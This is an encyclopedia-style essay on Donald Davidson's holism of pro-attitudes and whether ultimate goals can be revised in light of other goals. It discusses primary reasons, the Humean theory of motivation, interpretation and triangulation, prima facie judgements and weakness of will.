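# Holism of attitudes: whether an agent's goals can be revised in the light of its other goals

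## Goals, sub-goals and three ways of revising them

Holism of attitudes is a claim in the philosophy of action, the branch of philosophy that studies what it is to do something for a reason. People want some things only for the sake of others, and they often drop or restrict a goal when it clashes with something else they want. Holists think this happens because what a person wants, and whether it makes sense to want it, depends on the other things the person wants. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) held that desires depend on one another in this way, and philosophers still disagree about what he meant and whether he was right.

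The claim bears on which of an agent's goals are open to revision and on what grounds. In *Practical Reason*, Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) describe practical reason as the general human capacity to settle, by reflection, what one is to do. Someone who reflects in this way usually already has goals. She may ask how to reach them or whether to keep them, and it is much less clear how reflection could answer the second question.

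### How a desire and a belief explain an action

Suppose someone flips a light switch. Asked why, she might say that she wanted to turn on the light. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001), Davidson divided explanations of this sort into two parts. The person has a *pro-attitude* towards actions of a certain kind (here, actions that turn on the light), and she believes that what she is doing is of that kind. Davidson called the pair the primary reason for the action. Neither part is enough by itself. Someone who wants light but thinks the switch is a doorbell does not yet have a reason to flip it, and neither does someone who knows what the switch does but is content to sit in the dark. In conversation, people usually mention only one part because the other is obvious.

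"Pro-attitude" is a deliberately broad term. Davidson used it for desires and urges, moral views, aesthetic principles, economic prejudices, social conventions, and public and private goals, so far as these are attitudes of an agent towards actions of some kind. It covers a lifelong love of children as well as a momentary whim. Everyday English has no word quite so broad, so philosophers often use "desire" in a sense that includes the motive of a person who acts from a grim sense of duty.

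Someone can also have a pro-attitude towards something without having concluded that it is worth doing. Davidson's example is a man who has a yen all his life to drink a can of paint and never believes, even as he gives in, that it would be worth it. The yen still explains why he drinks the paint. From the man's point of view there was something to be said for the action, though Davidson admits this is a rather anaemic kind of justification.

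The person who flips the switch also turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler to the fact that she is at home. In Davidson's view she has done one thing, which has four descriptions. Her desire for light explains why she flipped the switch but not why she alerted the prowler. Davidson therefore holds that a desire and a belief are a primary reason for an action under a given description only if the agent favours actions with a certain property and believes that the action, under that description, has that property. The desire is also general. Any of an indefinite number of actions, differing in movement or timing, would satisfy a desire to turn on the light, and this leaves the agent room to choose among means.

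Davidson's main thesis in the 1963 paper was that the primary reason for an action is also its cause. A person can have a reason for doing something and do it, yet do it for some other reason. Davidson argued that the word "because" marks this difference, and that the difference is causal. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of this dispute, credits him with overturning a consensus that reasons could not be causes and with making the causal view dominant. Hossein Khani (2021) recounts in *Davidson on Pure Intending* that Davidson at first thought talk of an agent's intention only redescribed the action in terms of its reasons, but later came to treat intention as a distinct attitude that stands between reasons and action.

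### Ends, sub-goals and means

An *end* is something an agent aims at. One of Davidson's examples is a traveller who turns left at a fork because he wants to get to Katmandu. Suppose he is going there to see a friend. Reaching Katmandu is then a *sub-goal*, an end he pursues because it serves a further end. Seeing the friend is an *ultimate end* if he does not pursue it for the sake of anything else. Making money is probably the most familiar sub-goal. Davidson remarks in *The Problem of Objectivity* (1995) that people would not want to make money unless they believed it would put them in a position to get things they need or value.

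An ultimate end, in this sense, is one the agent pursues for no further reason, and it need not be important. When someone says he did something "for no reason", Davidson understands him to mean that he had no reason beyond wanting to do it. The man who finally drinks the paint may be in this position, and if so, drinking the paint is an ultimate end of his, however trivial or foolish. An agent can have more than one ultimate end, and most people appear to have several.

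An observer can know what someone is aiming at without knowing why they are aiming at it. Davidson's James goes to church to please his mother. That is his intention in going, but he may want to please her because he enjoys doing so or because he thinks it his duty. If he stopped enjoying it, he might stop going, but if he acts from duty he would still have the same reason to go. Motives can also mix. A gardener may weed both for the sake of the lawn and because he likes weeding, so if he loses interest in the lawn he still has a reason to weed.

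*Means-end reasoning* is reasoning from an end, and beliefs about how to reach it, to an action or a sub-goal. In the encyclopedia entry *Instrumental Rationality*, Way gives the example of a person who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for her to stop buying cigarettes and spend less time around smokers, and irrational to take no means to her end. Philosophers call this instrumental rationality. Sylvan notes in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* that many of them assume being rational in action consists at least partly in coordinating means and ends.

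Having an end does not entail that one ought to take the means to it, because, as Way points out, the means may be wicked or crazy. For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* separates whether an agent ought to have, or has reason to have, an attitude from whether that attitude coheres with her other attitudes. A jealous poisoner who throws away a powder because he has learned that it is harmless makes his plans more coherent, but he still ought not to be planning a poisoning. When philosophers ask whether it "makes sense" for someone to want a thing, they may mean either question, and an answer about coherence need not settle what the agent ought to do.

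Means also relate to ends in more than one way. Davidson mentions a gardener who pulls weeds because he wants a beautiful lawn. The weeding causes the lawn to improve later, and something else, such as a neighbour's help, might have produced the same improvement. Davidson also discusses the philosopher A. I. Melden's example of a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. Given the rules of the road, raising the arm is the signalling, or the greater part of it. Davidson uses these examples for other purposes and does not contrast them, but the contrast matters once an agent begins to reconsider. A gardener who doubts his means has to ask a factual question, whether pulling weeds will produce the lawn. Where the means is part of the end, the agent also has to ask whether this is what achieving the end would amount to. Someone who wants a good evening and settles on the opera faces both questions,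 since the opera, if it goes well, will be a large part of the good evening.

### Two claims that carry Hume's name

Much of the dispute about holism depends on what a desire is. Here we need to distinguish two claims named after David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher who argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Many writers treat them as one claim. Myers (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Paul Hurley*, distinguishes them because he thinks that Davidson accepted one and rejected the other.

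The *Humean theory of motivation* holds that beliefs alone never move someone to act, and that a pro-attitude must always be present too. This applies even to *normative beliefs*, which are beliefs about what one has reason to do. A smoker may believe that cigarettes are ruining his lungs and that he has every reason to stop. If the theory is correct, he will not throw the packet away unless he also wants to stop, or wants something that stopping would give him.

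According to the *Humean account of pro-attitudes*, a pro-attitude is fundamentally a disposition to do what one believes will bring about its object. In Myers's example, the desire to win at chess amounts to a readiness to take any step that one expects to make victory more likely. Thoughts and feelings may accompany a desire, and stronger desires may prevent the disposition from leading to action. But the account gives no independent role to a judgement that the object is good. If a person who wants a fine lawn says that a fine lawn is desirable, the Humean takes her remark to express her desire, not a separate belief that the desire must conform to.

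Someone can accept the Humean theory of motivation without this account, because the claim that action always requires a pro-attitude leaves open what a pro-attitude is. They could add, as Myers does, that desires normally respond to beliefs about reasons, or they could say instead that wanting a thing consists partly in taking it to be good. On either view, the smoker still needs a desire in order to stop, as the Humean theory requires.

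This choice affects how desires can be revised. If desires contain views about what is good or what one has reason to do, or can be judged by such views, a critic can also challenge a desire by showing that the view is mistaken. A disposition cannot be mistaken, though a Humean can still criticise a desire that rests on a false belief about means.

### The chess player

Myers illustrates the issue with a chess player. She wants to win. She believes, however, that she has reason to try to win only so far as this would help her to develop certain skills. She also believes that she would have the best chance of winning if she played weak opponents, and she does not believe that playing weak opponents would help her to develop the skills. Winning is her sub-goal, then, and the skills are the end it serves. Myers thinks it quite possible that she has no disposition whatever to seek out weak opponents,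 and he uses the case against the Humean account of pro-attitudes, which Kirk Ludwig has defended against him. The case is useful quite apart from that quarrel, because with small changes it separates three questions that are easy to confuse:

- (a) May an agent drop a sub-goal because it no longer serves its end?
- (b) May an agent drop or limit a sub-goal because it conflicts with another of her ends?
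- (c) May an agent revise an ultimate end in the light of her other ends?

To ask whether an agent may revise a goal is to ask whether her other ends can make it reasonable for her to stop wanting it. Nobody doubts that people also stop wanting things through boredom, illness or age.

For question (a), suppose that the player joined a club whose members were all stronger than she was, and that after two years she beats every one of them without effort. Winning there no longer teaches her anything. She can stop caring about club games and pursue the same end by other means, perhaps by entering harder tournaments or studying endgames. Almost everyone accepts that this is reasonable, Humeans included, since the revision leaves her end exactly where it was. Philosophers often say, in a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses, that reasons for ends "transmit" to reasons for means.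 Once she gives up the belief that winning at the club improves her play, her interest in the skills no longer gives her any reason to win there. The weak opponents in the original case belong under the same heading. She keeps the goal of winning and simply does not extend it to games that would do nothing for her skills. (If she has meanwhile come to enjoy victory for its own sake, she has a second reason to win, and it survives.)

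In question (b), the sub-goal still serves the goal it was adopted for. Suppose the strong tournaments take place at weekends, she would improve fastest by trying to win all of them, and she also wants to spend weekends with her children. Her beliefs about chess are correct, and so is her reasoning from the skills to the tournaments. If she nevertheless enters only one tournament a month, her grounds for the restriction come from outside that reasoning. People constantly make such adjustments, and few philosophers would call them unreasonable, but how they come about is harder to explain. Perhaps her desire to win is unchanged, but on most weekends her desire to be with her children outweighs it. Or perhaps her desire to win already took the children into account, so that she never wanted victories that took so much time away from them. Both explanations are consistent with her entering one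 tournament a month, but they differ over whether she still has some inclination to play on a Saturday at home.

Question (c) is the most disputed of the three. Suppose the player develops her skills for the sake of nothing further. To revise this end, she must stop aiming at the skills, or aim at something else instead, because of how that aim relates to her other aims. The ground for revision in the club example is unavailable, because there is no further end that the skills could fail to serve. Merely giving chess less time when her children need her would not count as revision either, since she could do that and remain as devoted to the skills as ever. Apparent examples are easy to misread. If she realises that she had wanted to play well all along to impress her father, who has lost interest in chess, then her skill was a sub-goal from the start and the case falls under question (a).

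One view of rationality leaves very little room for revision of this kind. In *Rationality, instrumental*, the published version of his encyclopedia entry, Way (2012) reports the suggestion that instrumental rationality might be all of practical rationality, so that acting rationally is just taking suitable means to one's ends. Someone who accepts this can criticise the player's choice of tournaments, but it is hard to see what she could say against an ultimate end as such. Way observes that the view has serious consequences for morality, since it suggests that being moral is not always rational, and that some philosophers think a proper understanding of instrumental rationality gives reason to reject it. Those who reject the view in order to defend the revision of ultimate ends have to explain what reasoning about an ultimate end would consist in, given that it cannot be reasoning about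 what the end is for.

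## Davidson's claim that desires depend on one another

Holism seems to offer a starting point for reasoning about ultimate ends. If what a person wants depends on what else she wants, her other desires may bear even on an end she wants only for its own sake. How much this helps depends on the kind of dependence, and Davidson states the claim only briefly.

In "The Problem of Objectivity", the first essay in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Davidson claims that desires depend on one another. He uses "attitude" for a way of taking a thought that a sentence could express. For example, one can believe that it will rain, want it to rain, or fear that it will. He distinguishes two forms of holism. *Inter-attitudinal* holism concerns relations between attitudes of different types, such as the dependence of desires on beliefs. *Intra-attitudinal* holism concerns relations within a single type,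 such as those among a person's beliefs or among her desires. For desires, it requires that a person have many of them and that they stand in certain relations to one another, which help determine which desires they are.

Davidson's worked example is about belief. Someone who wonders whether she is seeing a black snake must believe many things about snakes, for instance that they are animals, have no feet and are smaller than mountains. There is no fixed list of such beliefs, and she could be wrong about any one of them. But if she were wrong about nearly all of them, we could no longer correctly describe her as thinking about a snake. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, points out that Davidson gives no parallel example for desires.

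Davidson comes closest to arguing for this claim in "Representation and Interpretation" (1990), where he asks whether a chess-playing computer really wants to win. He argues that wanting to win at chess takes a general grasp of what winning is, some idea of a rule, and the idea of an activity that people may pursue for its own sake. He adds that an ordinary desire to win competes with other values and fades after repeated frustration, and he concludes that a creature must have many desires to have one. (He sees no reason in principle why an artefact could not meet these conditions.) Most of this concerns concepts and beliefs, and only the remark about competition concerns desires. There Davidson moves rather quickly from suggesting that wanting something requires the possibility of having other desires to concluding that one must actually have them. A creature that could acquire competing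 desires, but happened to have none, would meet the first condition but not the second.

In *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument* (2016), Robert Myers and Claudine Verheggen take Davidson to be suggesting that the contents of pro-attitudes are, in their words, "typically conditioned by other pro-attitudes". Ludwig objects that Davidson says only that desires compete, and two desires can compete without either affecting what the other is a desire for. Ludwig seems right about the chess passage. But in "The Problem of Objectivity" Davidson also claims that the content of any attitude depends on its place in the whole network, and nothing suggests that he meant to exclude desires.

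Davidson holds that although desires depend on one another, a person can change one without changing them all. He compares a mind to a spider's web, in which a change of tension at one point moves many other parts, though a few adjustments elsewhere can leave most of the web where it was. He observes that ambitions and tastes mostly change very slowly. He also thinks that two people can count as wanting the same thing if their states of mind are similar enough for each to understand the other.

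### The argument from interpretation

Davidson argues for holism mainly by considering how one person could come to understand another from scratch. In "Expressing Evaluations" (1984) he imagines an interpreter who does not know what a speaker's words mean, what she believes or what she wants. The interpreter can watch what she does. Davidson assumes that the interpreter can also discover which of two sentences she would rather have true, even before he understands them.

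The first difficulty is that any choice reflects both beliefs and desires. Davidson illustrates this with a climber who wants to see into the next valley. K1 is the easier mountain but may not give her the view, while K2 is harder but certain to give it. Suppose climbing K1 and getting the view is worth 10 to her, climbing K1 and missing it is worth 0, and climbing K2 is worth 5. If *p* is the probability she gives to a view from K1, the expected value of climbing K1 is 10*p*, so she will prefer it to K2 when *p* is greater than one half. An observer who knows how she values the outcomes can therefore learn something about her beliefs from the mountain she chooses.

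An observer who does not know her values learns much less from seeing her set off up K1, because her behaviour fits two different desires equally well. She may want the view as much as Davidson imagines, and think it likely. Or she may mainly want an easy walk, and value K1 with the view at 10, K1 without it at 8 and K2 at 2. With those values she would climb K1 even if she were certain there would be no view.

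The observer could wait for a day when cloud covers the top of K1. A climber who wanted the view would think she was unlikely to get it there and take K2, while one who wanted an easy walk would still take K1. If she takes K2, this is evidence that she wanted the view, but only if she has no strong dislike of walking in cloud, because someone who wanted an easy walk and hated the damp might also have taken K2. To find out whether she hates the damp, the observer has to see what she does in other places, such as a foggy street, where her behaviour will also depend on what else she wants. If she goes out in the fog every morning without complaint, he can reasonably conclude that she climbed K2 for the view, but he has to settle several of her desires together to reach that conclusion.

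Davidson turned to decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, to show that a problem with so many unknowns could have a solution. Frank Ramsey had outlined how to work out the strength of an agent's beliefs and desires from enough of her simple preferences. Ramsey's method used gambles, but an interpreter who does not know an agent's language cannot tell whether she understands that she is being offered one. Davidson therefore adopted a later version by Richard Jeffrey, which does not use gambles.

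In an example Davidson uses to illustrate Jeffrey's version, a person wants two sentences equally to be true: that tomorrow will pass without a nuclear war, and that she will find a quarter on the pavement. Yet she would mind the falsity of the first far more, because she thinks it almost certainly true and the second almost certainly false. In Jeffrey's theory, a tautology (a sentence that is bound to be true) has a desirability of zero, and this equals the average of the desirabilities of any sentence and its negation, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that both sentences have a desirability of 1, and that she gives the first a probability of 0.99 and the second a probability of 0.01. Then the negation of the first has a desirability of −99 and the negation of the second a desirability of about −0.01. An interpreter can work out the probabilities from the desirabilities, but he needs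 those of the negations too, because he could not tell from her attitude to the two sentences alone which she expects to be true.

Davidson's interpreter then begins to assign meanings. If the speaker gives a sentence a high probability when, and only when, it is raining nearby, the interpreter can suppose the sentence means that it is raining. He tests this guess against other sentences, such as one that seems to be about a patter on the roof. In Davidson's account, the interpreter learns what the speaker believes and desires, and what her words mean, only at the end and all at once.

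Interpretation can't begin unless the interpreter assumes there is a pattern to find. This assumption is the *principle of charity*, a name that Davidson and the American philosopher W. V. Quine took from Neil Wilson. The interpreter must take the speaker to be largely coherent and correct about the world they share. In "Mental Events" (1970), in a passage that Myers quotes, Davidson recommends finding the speaker "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", all by the interpreter's own standards.

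An interpreter cannot choose to withhold charity in this sense, so the name is slightly misleading. Suppose the climber preferred K1 to K2, K2 to staying at home, and staying at home to K1, and all her other preferences were similarly inconsistent. An interpreter would have no grounds for saying she wanted the view, an easy walk, or anything else. An interpreter can describe an occasional lapse only because the rest of what a person does makes sense. Davidson remarks that the less rational people become, the harder it is to say in detail how they have gone wrong.

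The argument for holism rests mainly on the consistency requirement in the passage from "Mental Events", because consistency concerns how a person's own desires fit together. To check whether she is a lover of the good, an interpreter compares her desires with what he himself thinks good, which he could in principle do one desire at a time.

### Content, evidence and justification

The claim that a desire depends on other desires could mean several things. The others might determine what it is a desire for (its *content*). They might be part of the *evidence* that the person has it. Or they might be part of what *justifies* her in having it. The climber's indifference to damp is evidence that she climbed K2 for the view. It does not follow that her desire would have had a different content if she had minded the damp, and her indifference does not justify her in wanting the view.

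Davidson's argument most directly supports the claim that evidence about one desire depends on assumptions about others. A single choice shows what a person wants only if one makes assumptions about her other attitudes, usually including other desires. Asking her does not avoid the problem, because Davidson's interpreter does not yet know what her words mean and can find out only by working out what she believes and wants.

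An interpreter may need to know an agent's other desires to identify one of them, but it does not follow that the content of that desire depends on the others. A detective may need twenty clues to identify a thief, but the clues do not make anyone the thief. Davidson adds the premise that attitudes are by nature states that other people can interpret. In "Representation and Interpretation" he writes that "what we could not interpret is not thought". If an ideally placed interpreter could discover everything there is to the content of a desire, but only by fitting the desire into a pattern with others, then the pattern plausibly helps to make it the desire it is.

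Ludwig doubts this premise. He agrees that people must be able to understand a language where its speakers use it, or it would be useless for communication. But he denies that every speaker must therefore be intelligible to every possible interpreter in every possible environment. Two speakers might, for instance, share too few concepts. If he is right, one can accept everything said about the climber and still hold that her desire for the view has its content independently of her other desires.

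Even if we grant the premise, some desires seem to contribute much more to content than others. Davidson says the same of beliefs: a belief that it is raining today contributes almost nothing to the content of one's other beliefs about rain, while a belief about how rain forms contributes a great deal. Suppose someone says she wants to win at chess but does not care whether anyone follows the rules, and would be just as happy if a clerk recorded her as the winner by mistake. It would be more accurate to say that she wants the title. Whether she also wants a cup of coffee makes no difference to what she wants from chess.

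Davidson's argument gives least support to the claim that desires depend on one another for their justification, which is the claim that someone hoping to revise an ultimate end would most like to have. Davidson notes that the decision theories he relies on restrict only the relations among preferences, not any particular preference. Suppose the chess player ranks her skills above weekends with her children, the weekends above her job, and her job above her skills. Consistency requires her to change something, but she could restore it by caring either less or more about chess, and consistency alone does not favour either. The principle of charity does require an interpreter to find most of her values reasonable in order to understand her, but it does not give her a reason to give up chess.

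Davidson seems to have intended a fairly modest claim. Malpas, in *Davidson's Holism*, quotes him as writing, "My form of holism is mainly a logical constraint." Malpas regards this as much narrower than the holism he develops from Davidson's work, which also includes Davidson's views about the indeterminacy of interpretation and about how the environment fixes what thoughts are about. A logical constraint, in the ordinary sense, limits which attitudes a person can have in combination. It does not describe how one desire changes another or make one desire a reason for another.

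The constraint is also looser for desires than for beliefs. A man who believes both that he is at home and that he is not has contradicted himself, but if he wants both to stay at home and to go out, he has made no mistake, though he does have to choose. In "The Objectivity of Values" (1995), Davidson insists that obligations can conflict in the same way, so that a man may have real obligations both to stay with his ailing mother and to join the resistance. Davidson accommodates such cases by treating the judgements behind them as prima facie, meaning that each ranks actions only relative to a stated consideration. Logic therefore connects desires mainly through the order in which a person ranks them.

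### Triangulation and shared values

In his later work Davidson added an argument about what determines which thing a thought is about. Ludwig illustrates the problem with someone watching the news on television. The causes of her reaction include the stimulation of her eyes, the television set, events in the Middle East and ultimately the Big Bang. Davidson held that nothing about a solitary person could settle which of these causes the person is thinking about. On his account, when two people react to something in similar ways, and also react to each other's reactions, the object of their thoughts lies where the two chains of causes meet. He called this process *triangulation* because the two people and the object form a triangle.

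Davidson thought that such exchanges also give people the idea of a mistake. In Ludwig's example, my companion says "rabbit" when I can see that the animal is a hedgehog. I may conclude that she means something unusual by the word or, if the animal's head is hidden from her, that she is mistaken. Davidson held that a creature without the idea of a mistake could have no beliefs.

Ludwig objects that two people on a sofa have many causes of their reactions in common, not only the television. Verheggen replies that the speakers themselves settle which cause is relevant, because they can recognise and discuss cases in which their responses diverge. Ludwig answers by imagining a woman alone on one side of an island and a man alone on the other. If the behaviour of each were compatible with very different accounts of their thoughts, he thinks those accounts would fit together once the two met,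 so having a companion would not make her thoughts any more definite.

Davidson extended triangulation to values. In "Expressing Evaluations" he argues that the objects of people's desires, like those of their beliefs, are what cause them. An interpreter must therefore identify objects he shares with the speaker and assume that they cause her to want much the same things as they cause him to want. In "The Objectivity of Values" he adds that people learn evaluative words in the same way as other words. A child hears "Rain!" when it is raining and "That was wrong" when someone has behaved badly, and eventually learns to apply both expressions to new cases. Just as red things tend to make people believe that they are red, precious things tend to make people prize them. Davidson concludes that two people can disagree about whether an act was good only if they share enough criteria to be disagreeing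 about the same thing, but he notes that agreement does not make a value judgement true.

Ludwig objects that desires differ from beliefs on this point. An interpreter can learn what "the moon is full" means because the speaker tends to accept the sentence when the moon is full. Beliefs are supposed to match the world, so a speaker's surroundings are a guide to what she believes. But a person who wants something usually wants the world to change, so desires aren't supposed to match it. Someone lost in a desert, for example, wants water even though there is none nearby to cause the desire. An interpreter must therefore work out what people want indirectly, by asking which desires would make sense of their behaviour given their beliefs. Ludwig concludes that there is a direct argument that people must share beliefs about their surroundings, but no such argument for desires.

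This is a serious objection to the argument for shared values, but if anything it supports the holism of pro-attitudes. When an interpreter cannot infer a desire from the speaker's surroundings, he has to rely more on how it fits with her other attitudes, as the observer did with the climber.

Myers replies on Davidson's behalf that people first triangulate on the subject matter of their normative beliefs, their beliefs about what they have reason to do. Unlike a desire, a normative belief is supposed to be correct. Myers thinks its correctness depends on what Davidson called the "attitude-causing" properties of things, and argues that these properties must be both normative and causal. Triangulation then fixes the contents of normative beliefs directly and those of desires indirectly, because on Myers's view a person's desires as a whole aim to get normative matters right. For example, if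 a hiker finds an injured stranger, features of the situation would cause her to believe that she has reason to help, and her desire to help would normally respond to that belief.

The reply requires that the badness of an act can affect people causally and, given Davidson's view of causation, that the act's physical properties determine how bad it is. Many philosophers think that no property could meet these requirements and still be genuinely normative. Myers admits that the difficulty is daunting, but he points out that philosophers take Davidson's equally controversial views about mind and action seriously. The reply also changes Davidson's claim that desires depend on one another. Myers holds that they only appear to, because the normative beliefs they respond to depend on one another.

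Ludwig doubts that triangulation would yield shared values even if it did apply to normative beliefs. Someone who judges it wrong to stick pins in people, he suggests, may be responding only to the pinpricks and the pain, and may infer the wrongness from a principle against causing needless harm. People with other principles could use the word "wrong" to guide their conduct in much the same way but apply it to quite different acts. Ludwig also imagines a group of sociopaths who settle on an island and, over several generations, lose most of their moral vocabulary. He thinks visitors could understand them without great difficulty. Myers does not accept such cases as counterexamples.

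Davidson could perhaps accept more of the sociopath case than it first appears, since he asks only for enough agreement to make sense of the differences. In Ludwig's telling, even the sociopaths share with their visitors the norms of prudence and of forming beliefs on evidence. An islander who stores food for the winter and mends his roof before the rains is easy to understand, whatever he thinks about harming his neighbours. To understand him, the visitors must find that his desires fit with one another and with his beliefs, but they do not have to think those desires are good.

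## How a further goal can overturn a conclusion about means

The islander who mends his roof before the rains has reasoned from an end to a means. Suppose the only planks on the island are those of his fishing boat. They would still keep out the rain, so his reasoning about the roof contains no mistake. But he also wants to fish, which gives him a good reason to leave the boat alone. This is a case of question (b), where a sub-goal conflicts with another of his ends. It is not obvious how a conclusion can fail when nothing was wrong with the argument for it.

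In a deductive argument, further premises cannot stop the conclusion from following. If all humans are mortal and Socrates is human, then Socrates is mortal, whatever else we learn about him. An argument is *defeasible* if further premises can overturn its conclusion even though the original premises remain true. Small (2022), in *The Practicality of Practical Inference*, takes practical reasoning to be defeasible. He discusses an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, the British philosopher whose book *Intention* (1957) revived interest in practical reasoning. A man over sixty knows that vitamin X is good for men of his age and that pigs' tripes are full of it, so when he sees some tripe he helps himself. Small points out that the man could be right about the vitamin, and right to care about his health, and still be wrong to eat the tripe. He may be a vegetarian, for instance, or the dish may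 be meant for someone else.

### Avoiding a car crash

In *Intention*, Anscombe considers an argument that begins with the order "Do everything conducive to not having a car crash", adds that a particular action would be conducive to this, and concludes with an order to perform that action. Anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion, so practical reasoning seems to have the rigour of a proof. Anscombe objects that nobody could accept the opening order after thinking about what it involves. A driver can avoid a crash by turning into the gateway on her left and abandoning her car there, or by doing the same on her right. The order requires her to do both, which is impossible.

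So far the driver has only one goal. She gets into difficulty because she has turned a sensible goal into an instruction to take every means to it. If she adopted a weaker instruction, to do *something* that will prevent a crash, either gateway would do, but this would still be a strange way to drive. To explain why she carries on along the road at a moderate speed, we have to mention other things she wants, such as getting home and still having a car in the morning. Driving home carefully is a worse way of avoiding a crash than abandoning the car, because it leaves a small chance of having one, but she prefers it because avoiding a crash is only one of her goals.

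Aune, in *Formal Logic and Practical Reasoning*, remarks that a famous example of Aristotle's seems to begin with what Anscombe would call an insane premise, that everything sweet must be tasted. He suggests a more charitable reading, in which someone wants to taste something sweet and has only a sweet apple and a sour lemon in front of her. Everything sweet *here* must then be tasted, because only the apple will satisfy her desire. The premise is harmless in this setting only because nothing is wrong with the apple.

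### Sweet but poisonous

In "Intending" (1978), Davidson considers someone who holds that it is desirable to eat something sweet and undesirable to eat something poisonous. Suppose we write these attitudes as general laws, so that any act of eating something sweet is desirable and any act of eating something poisonous is undesirable. Eating a piece of candy that is both sweet and poisonous would then be both desirable and undesirable, which is a contradiction if no undesirable act is desirable. Yet people can like sweet things and avoid poison without contradicting themselves. Davidson concludes that a general law is the wrong way to express what someone wants.

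Davidson had already encountered the problem in "How is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970), where many of the examples are moral. For example, a man ought to do something because it will save a life, and ought not to do it because it will be a lie. Some philosophers avoid the contradiction by allowing only one ultimate moral principle, or by adding a higher principle that settles which of the others takes precedence. Davidson rejected this approach because he thought that reasons for acting were irreducibly multiple, although he did not argue for that view in the paper.

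He proposed instead that each consideration supports only a *prima facie* judgement, relative to that consideration, which he wrote in the form

pf(*a* is better than *b*, *r*)

where *a* and *b* are actions and *r* is the consideration. The person with the candy can make two of them:

- pf(eating it is better than leaving it, it is sweet)
- pf(leaving it is better than eating it, it is poisonous)

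Davidson's "prima facie" judgements are not first impressions that may turn out to be false, as the term suggests in everyday English. Someone who discovers that the candy is poisoned does not learn that she was wrong about its sweetness, or wrong to count its sweetness in favour of eating it.

It matters that the judgement relates an action to a ground. Calling eating the candy both prima facie good and prima facie bad, without giving the grounds, avoids the contradiction but means only that there is something to be said for and against eating it. Davidson observes that this is probably true of any action. A person who knew only that much would have no idea what to do.

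Davidson took his model from reasoning about probability. A falling barometer makes rain almost certain, and a red sky at night makes dry weather almost certain. If both occur on the same evening, we cannot infer that it will almost certainly rain and also that it almost certainly won't. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel had argued that "almost certainly" describes how the evidence relates to the conclusion, and that the mistake is to treat it as part of the conclusion. On this view, a falling barometer makes rain probable to one degree, and a red sky makes it probable to another.

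To *detach* a conclusion is to assert it by itself, without the evidence that supports it. We cannot detach "it will almost certainly rain" just because the barometer is falling, since we may have other evidence. Similarly, we cannot detach "eating the candy is better than leaving it" just because the candy is sweet. If we could, we could also detach the opposite conclusion because the candy is poisonous, and the contradiction would return.

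The comparison also shows why it is hard to combine considerations. Suppose a weather diary records 100 evenings with a falling barometer, 90 of which were followed by rain, and 100 evenings with a red sky, 10 of which were followed by rain. Ten of the evenings had both. Given these figures, rain could have followed all ten or none of them. To know what to expect when both signs appear, one has to look at the evenings that had both. Likewise, someone may count garlic in favour of one dish and chocolate in favour of another without wanting the two together.

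### All things considered

The person with the candy will presumably reach a third judgement, that leaving it is better given that it is both sweet and poisonous. If she includes everything relevant that she knows, believes and values, which Davidson abbreviates as *e*, she makes an *all-things-considered* judgement of the form pf(*a* is better than *b*, *e*). Davidson says that this judgement does not follow logically from the narrower ones, and that we have no general formula for working it out from them. He thought moral reasoning was no worse off in this respect than weather forecasting.

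The all-things-considered judgement is still relative to *e*, and Davidson argued that a relative judgement cannot by itself lead to action. Someone who acts has also judged *unconditionally* that *a* is better than *b*. In "Intending" he calls this an all-out judgement and identifies an intention with such a judgement. A person makes this judgement for the same reason that she acts. The candy's sweetness may be enough to explain why someone ate it, but we cannot reconstruct from it everything she took into account.

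Davidson also considered how the agent's other goals affect what she intends. If I intend to eat something sweet, I do not describe my intention more accurately by adding "provided it isn't poisonous". No list could cover all the circumstances in which I would not eat something sweet. I believe that none of them will arise, and without that belief I would not have the intention. Davidson contrasts this with someone who intends to go home early from a party if the music is too loud. She dislikes loud music now, and this is her reason for planning to leave, so the condition is part of her intention.

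A chess player's intention to enter a tournament next month can depend on her concern for her children even if she never thinks of them when she signs up. She assumes the weekend is free. If one of the children falls ill, she has a reason to withdraw, even though her intention included no condition about illness. As Hossein Khani notes, Davidson later wrote that an agent's intentions must be consistent with her beliefs, but that this requirement narrows the alternatives without selecting one.

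### Weakness of will

Davidson introduced the distinction between relative and unconditional judgements to explain weakness of will, or incontinence, in which someone knowingly acts against her better judgement. In his definition, an agent is incontinent if she does one thing intentionally, believes that she could do another, and judges that, all things considered, the other would be better.

Davidson's best example of weakness of will is a man relaxing in bed after a hard day who remembers that he has not brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong, and getting up would spoil his calm and perhaps his sleep, so he concludes that, everything considered, he would do better to stay in bed. But the feeling that he ought to brush them is too strong for him, and he wearily gets up and does it. Davidson uses the example to show that weakness of will need not be a victory of pleasure over duty. He also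 quotes J. L. Austin's story of giving in to temptation without losing self-control, in which Austin takes two segments of an ice-cream pudding at a college dinner when there is one for each person.

Weakness of will looks impossible if we accept two other claims that Davidson found self-evident. The first is that someone who wants to do *x* more than *y*, and believes she is free to do either, will do *x* if she intentionally does either of them. The second is that someone who judges *x* better than *y* wants to do *x* more. Together they imply that when people intentionally do one of two things they believe they are free to do, they always do the one they judge better. The man in bed seems to be a counterexample.

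Davidson's solution is that both claims concern unconditional judgements, whereas the weak-willed person's better judgement is relative to his reasons. The man judges that staying in bed is better relative to everything he knows and values, but he judges unconditionally that getting up is better, so he gets up. These judgements do not contradict each other, just as a forecaster can admit that her evidence favours rain and still expect a dry day.

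The "all things" in *e* are only what the agent knows, believes and holds, so the relative judgement does not entail the unconditional one. Davidson agrees that it would if *e* contained every truth. As things are, the agent's attitudes can cause her to judge in a way that they do not support. The man's sense that he ought to brush his teeth causes him to get up, although he has already considered it and found it outweighed. He has a reason for brushing his teeth, but no reason for letting it prevail over his better reason for staying in bed. Davidson thought that people in this position cannot fully understand their own behaviour.

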